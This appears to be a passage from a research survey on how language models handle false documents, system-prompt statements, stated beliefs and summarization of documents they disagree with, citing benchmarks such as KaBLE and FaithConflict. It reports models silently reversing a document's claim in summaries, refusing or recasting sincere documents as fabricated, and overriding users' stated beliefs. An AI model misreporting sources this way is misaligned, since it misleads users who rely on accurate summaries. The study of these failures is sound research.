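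Famous subjects make a better test because the models are more likely to know the answer. When told to answer from its own knowledge, Claude followed the false sentence on 4 of the 34 most obscure items and none of the 33 most famous. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek followed it on 26 of the most obscure items and 13 of the most famous.

Every item appears under both instructions, so the experiment comes close to measuring pair accuracy. Under the first instruction, every model followed the document at least 91 percent of the time. If we count a model as correct under the second instruction whenever it keeps its own answer, GPT-5.5's pair accuracy would be between 68 and 77 percent, and DeepSeek's between 17 and 26 percent. GPT-5.5 clearly distinguishes the two instructions, while DeepSeek mostly answers from the document under both.

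With no instruction, GPT-5.5 and Claude had followed the false sentence on 98 and 99 percent of the 450 questions, so the wording made a large difference. Gentler methods had much less effect on these two models. When Jeripity Venkata reminded each model, in the same message, of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98 percent of the time and Claude 94 percent. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own previous turn, the rates fell to 84 and 85 percent. DeepSeek was the exception, following the false sentence only 53 percent of the time after answering in a previous turn, less often than when it was told to use its own knowledge.

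### A plausible passage is harder to ignore

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much worse result from a similar instruction. They first asked each model, in several wordings, about two competing answers to a question, and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then showed the model a passage, the question and four options. The prompt told it to "ignore everything given to you", which literally includes the question, and to answer "based on your own belief".

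Some passages agreed with the model's belief. Others, taken from existing collections of conflicting answers, plausibly contradicted it. GPT-4o rewrote a third group to contradict known facts or logic. In one, the United States Navy starts using the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed. The table shows how often each model gave the answer it had originally believed.

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
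|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |

Even GPT-5.2, by far the strongest model in the test, gave its own answer only a third of the time when the prompt contained a plausible false passage. Passages were more persuasive still when they gave reasons for their answer, which lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 25.7 to 4.1 percent.

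GPT-5.5 follows a false sentence 6 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, a slightly older model from the same company, does much worse. The newer model may be better, but the tests also differ in several ways that would produce a gap.

One difference between the studies is the false text they used. Jeripity Venkata used a single unsupported sentence and picked the false name at random from entities of the same type, so some of the sentences were absurd. In one, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC was the father of Rand Paul, the American senator. Sun and colleagues used passages that could pass for ordinary reference text. When they varied only the plausibility of the text and kept the instruction the same, GPT-5.2's score changed by 38 points.

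The questions also differ, because Sun and colleagues deliberately used ones with more than one acceptable answer, some of them taken from contradictions within Wikipedia. One question asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in southern India. One passage points to fishing, and another to fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. A model that switches from "fishing" to the other answer has disobeyed the instruction, but its new answer isn't necessarily false. A model's answer about Kodimunai is also presumably easier to change than its answer about the capital of France. The 33.7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would get settled facts right.

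Only Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors. The instruction to ignore everything is forceful, but it gives the model no reason to distrust the passage.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Sun and colleagues tested whether a firmer instruction helps, but only on Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on", and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". When Mistral had to use its own knowledge despite a plausible contradiction in the prompt, it scored 18.5 percent with the weak wording, 15.3 with the neutral and 23.1 with the strong. Averaged over all the tasks in the study, the strong wording raised Mistral's score by about 4 points compared with the weak one, but lowered OLMo's by about 14. Firmer wording therefore does not seem to be a reliable fix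 for small models. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have done better with a firmer instruction or a warning.

### Asking the model to check the text

Asking a model to check a document before relying on it may not help. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested one kind of checking prompt, and it made models more likely to repeat falsehoods. Jeripity Venkata suggests a different kind, a system prompt that tells models to verify claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but didn't test it.

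Lai and Huang's main test used 1,827 questions about news events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the training cutoffs of the five models. Each question came with a true passage, a false one, and one that didn't contain the answer. They also asked every question without a passage, to find out which ones each model could answer from its training alone.

The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to resolve any conflict by giving the answer it believed correct. This instruction is closer to a plain question about the real world than any other in this section's document tests. The other main prompt, Verify, told the model to assess how reliable the passage was and then either answer from it or abstain.

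| Model | Gave the false passage's answer, baseline | Same, Verify | Correct with a true passage, baseline | Same, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Three of the models repeated the false passage about 80 percent of the time, even under the baseline prompt, which told them to give the answer they believed correct. A fluent news report may change what a model treats as correct.

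Verify made every model worse. For o4-mini, 976 answers changed from something else to the planted falsehood, and only 6 changed the other way. Over the 1,825 questions with complete results, that is

100 × (976 − 6) / 1,825 ≈ 53 percentage points.

In all five models, the rate of false answers rose more on questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage, so ignorance doesn't explain the increase. On those questions, the rate rose by 60 percentage points for o4-mini and by 37 for GPT-5.1.

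Verify also made the models too cautious with true passages, and most of the correct answers they lost there became abstentions. One question was which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, two Republican members of Congress, tried to form in April 2021. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it abstained with the true passage and gave the invented name "Freedom First Caucus" with the false one.

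The other half of the prompt, which told the model to answer from the passage, is probably at fault. A well-written false passage can pass a check for relevance and coherence, and the model then has to answer from it. To separate the effects of the two parts, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. Giving the passage priority without a check led to more false answers than the baseline, and adding the check reduced that number in all five models. The check seems to help, but the models mostly couldn't know about these events, and the relative size of the two effects may differ for facts they do know.

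A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge restored most of the correct answers about older events that Verify had displaced, between 82.5 and 98.9 percent depending on the model. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. Jeripity Venkata's successful instruction also combines this warning with priority for the model's own knowledge. Two separate experiments, one with single sentences and one with full passages, thus support the same wording for facts that a model learned in training.

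### Asking for both answers

A model doesn't always have to choose. It could tell the student that the website gives Lyon as the capital but that the real capital is Paris. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a prompt that takes the model through five steps:

1. State the answer that the text implies.
2. State the model's own answer.
3. Compare the two.
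4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Give a final answer.

The test used 2,250 questions with texts that a language model had altered, for instance by swapping names or adding a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0 percent correctly with an ordinary prompt. It answered 73.5 percent correctly with a simpler prompt that told the model to use the text but override it where it conflicted with established facts, and 78.1 percent with the five-step procedure. Most of the improvement therefore came from mentioning that the text might conflict with the facts, and the full procedure added less than 5 points.

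With no text, Gemini answered only 44.7 percent of the questions correctly, so the altered texts must have contained much useful information, and the scores of 63 to 78 percent aren't the share of falsehoods it resisted. Chen and colleagues ran a harsher test with 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. When the text asserted the most common misconception, accuracy was 15.0 percent with the ordinary prompt and 62.0 percent with the five steps.

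Writing down both answers wasn't enough. Without the comparison in step 3, accuracy on the altered texts fell to 66.0 percent, and without step 4 it fell to 65.1 percent, barely above the ordinary prompt. Step 2 also has a weakness, because the model gives its "own" answer with the false text already in the prompt.

The five steps have a price when the text is true. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 84.9 to 67.2 percent. If a share p of the texts is false, the five steps beat the ordinary prompt only when

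67.2(1 − p) + 78.1p > 84.9(1 − p) + 63.0p,

which requires p to be above about 0.54. More than half the documents would have to be false before the procedure paid off, and it takes about three times as much computing. Claude models gained less from it on false texts, between 2.2 and 4.6 points, partly because they did better with the ordinary prompt in the first place.

Models seldom give both answers unless the prompt explicitly tells them to. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues told models to combine their own knowledge with a passage, mentioned that the source wasn't always reliable, and let them choose more than one option. When the passage contained a plausible contradiction, the five open models picked exactly the two relevant answers at most 2.1 percent of the time. The student would most need a model to label which answer is true in the real world, but none of these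 studies measured whether models that give both answers do this correctly.

### Naming the real world

The student asked only about "real life" and didn't mention sources or reliability. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, made an early comparison of such wordings. They gave nine models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, 885 statements that included facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions and fiction. After each statement they asked either "Is this true?" or "Is this true in the real world?"

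A model that reads the first question as being about the actual world should give both questions the same answer. Khatun and Brown also tried two other wordings, one that appealed to well-reasoned arguments and one in which the user said they believed the statement. No model was perfectly consistent across all four wordings. Models were least consistent on controversies and misconceptions, and some were inconsistent even on plain facts. A small open model, zephyr-7b-alpha, was the most consistent, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

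The study is now mainly of historical interest. Khatun and Brown read the responses by hand because automatic methods of extracting a yes or no were unreliable. They give no rates for the separate wordings, so we can't tell how often the words "in the real world" changed an answer. They were testing whether models have a picture of the world stable enough for a fiction writer to alter, not whether the answers were true, so a model could do well by being consistently wrong. The prompts also contained no false text for "in the real world" to counteract.

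They then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement is true. The stories tended to start in the real world, which is a mild form of knowledge intrusion. In a typical one, unicorns don't exist until somebody goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

Li and colleagues tested the similar phrase "in reality", but only on models from 2022 or earlier, most of which barely responded to it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow an explicit instruction to use their own knowledge so well that they would probably also respond correctly to "in real life". But that instruction came with a warning about errors, which the student doesn't give.

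### Instructions in the system prompt

In the Lyon case, the false sentence is in the system prompt, where the student can't see it. Most of the experiments described so far don't test this arrangement. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt, and neither did Luo and colleagues, who call it an open question to what extent better prompting would help.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave six models questions that each could answer unaided, along with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. Adding a simple warning about misinformation to the system prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less likely to adopt the wrong answer, but made no significant difference to the other four models, which were small and open. Jeripity Venkata's results show a similar divide, with the three commercial models following the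 instruction to answer from their own knowledge far better than the two open ones.

Han and colleagues also varied where the false paragraph appeared in the conversation. All six models answered in line with it more often when it came in a separate user message than when it shared a message with the question. The difference was 5 to 8 points for most models and averaged 22 for Mistral-7B. Five of the six also answered in line with it more often when it came from the user than when it appeared as one of the model's own earlier messages.

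Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, seems to cause this deference to users. Before tuning, the four open models that Han and colleagues tested were all most easily misled when the false paragraph was in the assistant's turn. After tuning, three of them were most easily misled when it was in the user's turn. The experiment didn't place the false paragraph in the system prompt, so it doesn't show whether models would trust a company's false statement more than a user's.

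A system prompt can also create a scenario by giving the model a persona, without stating anything false about the world. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each prompt described its character but didn't dictate any answers.

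When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model with the system prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" replied that the government had filmed it on a secret Hollywood set. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it answered that the landing was real. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 1,486 questions on which three open models all changed their answers in this way.

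That number shows that the switch is easy to produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers had another model revise the questions, and where necessary the prompts, until the personas gave the false answers, and they discarded every question on which any of the three models failed to switch. The right answer is also debatable, since it depends on whether the user knows about the persona. The models do seem to retain the facts while playing a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that persona prompts changed what models said with little change in their internal representation of truth.

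The obvious next experiment would keep the persona and add "in real life" to the same questions. A second would put a bare false statement, such as the Lyon sentence, in the system prompt and have the user ask once about the real world and once about the scenario. No published study appears to have run either experiment.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) offers some evidence on where instructions work best, though its tests had nothing to do with truth. It gave five models 160 rules for an essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. Developers would have to test the model they use to know which position is better.

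*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) examined how models handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction over a competing one 76 to 85 percent of the time when the operator's instruction stood alone. They did so only 46 to 70 percent of the time when it was one sentence in an operator prompt of about 200 words and the competing instruction was also surrounded by realistic text. With this realistic text, models followed the later of the two instructions more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and setting tested. Nobody has checked whether false statements behave like conflicting instructions. If they do, the company should put its reminder to answer truthfully about the real France after the sentence about Lyon, and not in the middle of a long system prompt.

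## What a speaker believes or a document says, as against what is true

A statement about what a person believes or a document says is an attribution. It can be true even if the claim it reports is false, as with the brother who thinks the capital of France is Marseille. Suppose Ann believes the capital is Lyon and has a leaflet that says so. If a model is asked what Ann thinks, or what the leaflet says, answering "Paris" is a form of knowledge intrusion.

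A belief also differs from a scenario. The Lyon scenario includes the real rivers, but Ann's beliefs may not, since she may never have heard of the Rhône. A document says only what it states or clearly implies, so a summary that adds a true fact about the Rhône misreports the leaflet.

Some verbs, which linguists call factive, imply that the claim after them is true. "Ann knows that Lyon is the capital of France" is false, because nobody can know something false. "Remember" is usually factive, and so is "confirm" in "a study confirmed that". It therefore makes sense for a model to take the claim's truth into account when the verb is factive, but not when it is "believe" or "say".

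### The KaBLE benchmark

The best-known test of attribution is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) first ran it on 15 models in *Belief in the Machine*, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24. Dolan (2025) explains in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the team began with 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were facts checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were false statements made by changing details in facts. Applying 13 tasks to each sentence produces 13,000 questions.

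The task that drew the most attention has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. GPT-4o answered yes 98.2 percent of the time when X was true and 64.4 percent when X was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. Random guessing would score 33 percent, so R1 must have been consistently choosing another answer.

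Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o, in May 2024, were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For older models, the figure was 38.6 percent. When asked directly whether statements were true, the newer models answered correctly about 91 percent of the time for both true and false statements, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain the gap. In the belief task, they tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

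James Zou, the senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10 percent figure is a myth and asks for clarification. The explanation is correct, but the user asked about his own belief, so the answer is "10 percent". This concerns Zou because an AI tutor has to know what a student has misunderstood before it can help.

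The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent from true beliefs to false ones, and the older models' fell by 15.5 percent. Dolan reports that on false beliefs the newer models averaged 95 percent for third persons and 62.6 percent for the user. The newer models can therefore tell that a person may believe something false.

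The difference may come from what the question normally means. People seldom need to ask what they themselves believe, so a listener who hears "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" may take it to mean something more useful, such as "Am I right about X?" People wouldn't ask "Does Mary believe that X?" to find out whether X is true. In another KaBLE result that fits this explanation, changing the question to "Do I really believe that X?" lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 percent. "Really" suggests that the user wants more than their own words repeated, though they could also be asking whether they are sincere, which the model cannot know.

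KaBLE also tests the verb "know". If a user claims to know something false, the model should notice that the user can't know it, because knowledge requires truth. The models rarely pointed this out, and instead either tried to check the false statement or simply rejected it. Some also had trouble with nested claims such as "James knows that Mary knows X", which implies that X is true.

The models corrected the false belief when they should have acknowledged it. At least one account of the study, Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, made a similar mistake when it reported that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief".

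### Eighteen ways to state a belief

If models answer "Is X true?" when asked "Do I believe X?", their answers should depend heavily on how the belief and the instructions are worded. Nguyen and Salim tested this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), using ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used the same 1,000 sentences but replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident".

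Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims ranged from 50 points for "vaguely remember" to minus 14 for "seriously doubt", and was 28 for "believe". If a user says, "I seriously doubt that the Earth orbits the Sun. Do I seriously doubt it?", a model that judges whether the user is right will answer no, because the Earth does orbit the Sun. If the user doubts something false, the same model will answer yes. It would therefore do worse on true claims when the user doubts them and worse on false claims when the user believes them, as Nguyen and Salim found.

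The user's stated confidence mattered mostly at the top of the scale. The five largest models acknowledged at least 73 percent of the user's statements, true or false, at every confidence level from 0 to 80 percent. At 100 percent, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points. This may be because a user who is completely certain sounds more like someone asserting a fact.

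"Vaguely remember" doesn't fit that explanation, since it expresses little certainty. But "remember" is usually factive, meaning that what someone remembers must be true. If someone is said to vaguely remember that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade, one could fairly object that he doesn't remember it, because Urban II called it. Some of the 50-point gap may therefore reflect a correct understanding of the verb.

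The models' written reasoning often shows the misreading. When a user "supposed" that a false claim about the First Crusade was true, Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then listed the claim's errors and answered no. A judge model classified 9,000 such pieces of reasoning and found fact-checking in 42.9 percent of them. When the claim was false, answers with fact-checking were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest.

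That comparison doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, because some prompts that encourage it may also be harder for other reasons. Nguyen and Salim therefore added one of three instructions to the prompt. One required fact-checking, another said the model "may or may not" do it, and the third said "your job is not fact checking". All three mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief. The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models, in percent.

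| Expression | True claim, no instruction | False claim, no instruction | False claim, checking required | False claim, checking optional | False claim, checking not the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 86.2 | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 83.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 79.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 54.4 | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

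### How much of the failure is a misread task

For the original KaBLE wording, most of it seems to be. Averaging the individual results for "believe", the ten models acknowledged 61.7 percent of false beliefs without an added instruction and 92.8 percent when told that fact-checking wasn't their job. The instruction thus removed about four fifths of the errors:

(92.8 − 61.7) / (100 − 61.7) ≈ 0.81.

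The instruction removed a smaller share of the errors for other expressions, 63 percent for the group of four positive verbs in the table and 43 percent for "vaguely remember". Some of the largest effects were in models that had seemed very poor at the task. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from acknowledging 33 percent of false beliefs to 96 percent. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had little room to improve because they already acknowledged 93 and 97 percent.

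These figures could overstate how much understanding the question improves the scores. The right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise them. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". A better test would include questions whose answer is no, such as whether the user believes something they have just denied. Nguyen and Salim suggest a version of this for future work.

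They did run such a check on a different intervention. In nine of the ten models, attention to the false claim was significantly higher just before wrong answers than before right ones. Reducing that attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. Its accuracy in judging the same claims false, where the right answer is no, fell only from 83 to 80 percent. A greater tendency to answer yes therefore can't explain most of the improvement, but the method did little for the other nine models.

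The study tested no closed models, so it can't show how much of GPT-4o's drop came from misreading the task. R1 seems to have been answering a different question when it scored 14.4 percent, but nobody has published its score with the added instruction. The prompt's request for "the most accurate option" may encourage the misreading. In ordinary conversation, a model could acknowledge the belief and correct it by saying, "Yes, you said you believe that, but it's a myth." The multiple-choice format allows only one answer, so it can't show how often models would do both.

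### When the source is a document

Models have trouble reporting what false documents say, even when the request is as common and clear as "summarize this". *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured this with FaithConflict, a collection of 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template of about 264 words, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document contains a claim that models agree with, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun", and the other contains an opposing claim, such as "The Sun orbits around the Earth".

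The claims fall into three groups. The first, with 386 pairs, covers health myths, rejected science and social stereotypes. The second has 248 pairs about plain facts and mathematics. The third has 306 pairs about contested questions in politics, history and science, on which models should have no firm view.

Each model had to summarize the document in one sentence. Another model compared the summary with the document and labeled it as faithful or as one of several kinds of failure. On a sample of 100 summaries, its division into faithful and unfaithful matched the majority vote of five human judges every time. The main measure is

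FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim − share when it disagrees.

A model that reports every document equally well, regardless of content, has a FaithGap of zero. GPT-4o's FaithGap is 99.1 − 78.6 = 20.5 points. The next table gives results for seven of the 22 models and model versions. The last column shows the FaithGap when the model was prompted to think step by step before summarizing.

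| Model | Faithful when it agrees | Faithful when it disagrees | FaithGap | FaithGap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

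With the plain prompt, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu 3 8B to 32.3 points for Claude. On contested questions, all the gaps were within 5 points of zero, which suggests that a model alters a report only when it strongly favors one answer. Within a model family, larger models usually had larger gaps, perhaps because they have learned more facts or had more thorough safety training.

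The gaps for stereotypes and health myths don't isolate the effect of truth. A model may refuse to repeat "Black people are harder to work with" because it is offensive, rather than because it is false. When the document opposed Claude's views, Claude refused 19.4 percent of the time overall and 46.6 percent of the time in this group. The comparison is cleaner for facts and mathematics, where the gap was 32.7 points for Claude, 15.7 for GPT-4o and 13.7 for DeepSeek-V3.

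FaithConflict uses claims that almost any model will recognize as false, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that models often follow a false document even when asked for real-world truth. Most of the earlier tests used plausible falsehoods about little-known matters.

### Instructions to report only the document

Telling a model to stick to the document helps in many cases, as it did with beliefs. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document states, without adding their knowledge or judgment. The share of faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 78.6 to 96.1 percent for GPT-4o and from 83.2 to 97.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The instruction removed about 82 percent of the errors in both models, close to the share for "believe" in the KaBLE experiment. But Claude's share of faithful summaries rose only from 66.7 to 75.5 percent,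 and four of the fifteen models tested got worse.

Other results are harder to explain as a simple misreading. The researchers also asked what the study in each document concluded, and told the models to answer only from the document. GPT-4o had a gap of 24.0 points, even though almost the same instruction had nearly closed its gap in summaries. DeepSeek-V3's gap was only 4.4 points. A third format asked whether the document supported or contradicted its own claim, and told the models not to rely on their own knowledge. GPT-4o's gap was 22.5 points and Claude's was 37.2. Some models' views of a claim evidently affect what they report even when the question is clear. Zahraei and colleagues don't explain why the same kind of instruction worked so much better for GPT-4o's summaries.

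The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference when models summarized directly, changing every model's gap by less than 5 points. With step-by-step reasoning, a few gaps changed by more, and DeepSeek-V3's faithfulness on opposing documents fell from 71.6 to 60.0 percent without the system prompt. Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that surface framing can't switch the behavior off is too broad, because this prompt doesn't mention documents or reports, and a more specific instruction did switch off most of the behavior in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

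### Where the gap comes from in training

The open model families Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 include versions saved at successive stages of training. Supervised finetuning, the first stage after pretraining, trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favor the better answer in each pair. The final stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the FaithGap after each stage, in points.

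| Model | After finetuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO also changed the kind of error Tulu 3 70B made. The share of its summaries of opposing documents that silently reversed the claim rose from 2.8 percent before DPO to 23.9 percent after. Such a summary might report that a study found no harm when the document says it found harm, and someone who reads only the summary can't detect the reversal.

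Safety data in the training set could explain the problem, since examples of good behavior may teach models not to repeat misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a Llama-based model, one with safety examples and one without. After DPO, removing the safety examples lowered the gap on health myths, rejected science and stereotypes from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but raised the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem in sensitive areas, though more than four fifths of the gap in those areas remained without it.

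A better explanation may be that preference training rewards true answers without distinguishing a true statement about the world from a true statement about a document. The researchers gave pairs of faithful and unfaithful reports to the reward model for Tulu 3, a separate model that scores answers. It preferred the faithful report in 97.4 percent of pairs about contested questions, but in only 23.1 percent of pairs where the document contradicted a plain fact. With mathematics it mostly preferred the faithful report, so the explanation is incomplete. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the DPO method from the effect of the preferences in its data.

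Changing those preferences reduced Tulu 3 8B's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers did this by rerunning DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. They didn't measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

### Calling a sincere document fiction

A model may avoid reporting a document's false claim by describing a study as a thought experiment, a parody or a hypothetical scenario, even though the document presents the study as real. This removes the conflict with real-world facts, because a story about a study that found the Sun to orbit the Earth does not contradict them. But the user no longer learns that the document makes a claim about the real world, which someone checking a leaflet for false medical claims would need to know.

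Zahraei and colleagues saw this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mainly when they told it to think step by step about what the document claimed. With that instruction, it recast 57.5 percent of the opposing documents about health myths, rejected science and stereotypes. No other model recast more than 7.5 percent of them. Claude typically reasoned that the document was misinformation or a fabrication, and gave this as a reason not to report the claim. It described one document as a "fabricated and misleading text" that used the form of research to support an anti-Muslim stereotype.

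The label covers both calling a document fabricated and calling it hypothetical, and the study doesn't give separate rates for the two. Calling a document hypothetical is closer to confusing the real world with a scenario, because it implies that nobody was asserting anything, whereas a fabricated document is still an attempt to make readers believe something.

Across all the documents, Claude recast those it agreed with almost as often as those it disagreed with (30.9 and 36.7 percent). The similar rates suggest that it was often reacting to the template, with its unnamed institutions and lack of data, and not just to the claim. Reasoning lowered Claude's share of faithful summaries from 99.0 to 42.4 percent for agreeing documents and from 66.7 to 10.3 percent for opposing ones. Both shares fell by about the same amount, so its FaithGap, the difference between them, barely changed and didn't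 reflect the loss.

Claude was, in a sense, right to be suspicious, because the researchers had invented the studies. But its task was to summarize the documents, which it could do whether or not the studies existed. It could have written, "The document reports a study that found X, though it gives no data and may be fabricated," which would have conveyed both the finding and the doubt about it. The same suspicion can lead models to call accurate news hypothetical.

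Reasoning didn't have this effect everywhere. According to the study's summary, reasoning worsens faithfulness. The gap did grow in 17 of the 22 models, but it shrank in four versions of Tulu 3 and barely changed in Claude. On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, reasoning lowered the average share of unfaithful summaries across seven models from 40.9 to 30.5 percent. Recasting affected at most 7.6 percent of any model's summaries. That test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recast about 5 or 6 percent of the posts. The high rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore depend on artificial documents as well as on reasoning.

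### Is an open correction an error?

Suppose a study says that a certain determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, is 11, when the correct value is −1. A model might write, "The study reports that the determinant is 11. However, the correct value is −1." Both sentences are true, and the reader can tell that the first is about the study and the second is about mathematics.

FaithConflict accepts a faithful summary with a clearly separated note, for example in brackets, but counts a summary followed by a "however" correction as a failure. This difference seems too small to justify calling one faithful and the other unfaithful. Claude added this kind of correction after its summary for 23.4 percent of the opposing documents about facts and mathematics, which accounts for most of its errors in that group.

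The scoring of hedges is more questionable still. If a document says a study "confirmed" a claim, a summary that says the study "claims" it counts as unfaithful, because the wording is weaker. But "confirmed" implies that the claim is true, so a model that writes "A study confirmed that vaccines permanently alter human DNA" seems to endorse a falsehood, unless the reader attributes the whole sentence to the document. Adding "according to the document" is one of the clearest ways to report the document's claim intact without endorsing it, but the scoring penalizes that phrase as a hedge too.

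Some hedges do misrepresent the source. If a report says that its authors proved something and the summary says they "alleged" it, the summary understates the report's claim. The following breakdown of summaries of opposing documents shows how much depends on this choice of wording.

| Result | GPT-4o | Tulu 3 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with or without a separate note | 78.6% | 65.5% |
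| Hedged | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Added words such as "falsely" or "debunked" | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Summary followed by a correction | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Claim silently reversed | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Refused | 0.5% | 0% |

If hedged and corrected summaries count as faithful for both kinds of document, GPT-4o's gap falls from 20.5 to 13.7 points and Tulu's from 31.2 to 26.5. Counting this way favours the models, since some hedges are misleading, but the gap is still substantial. Most of Tulu's remaining gap is silent reversal, which is wrong on any view of what a summary should do. On the Reddit posts, reversals occurred in only 2 of 4,592 responses, and hedging was the most common failure for most models. Many of those hedges may be fair, because "the author claims" is a normal way to report what someone says on Reddit.

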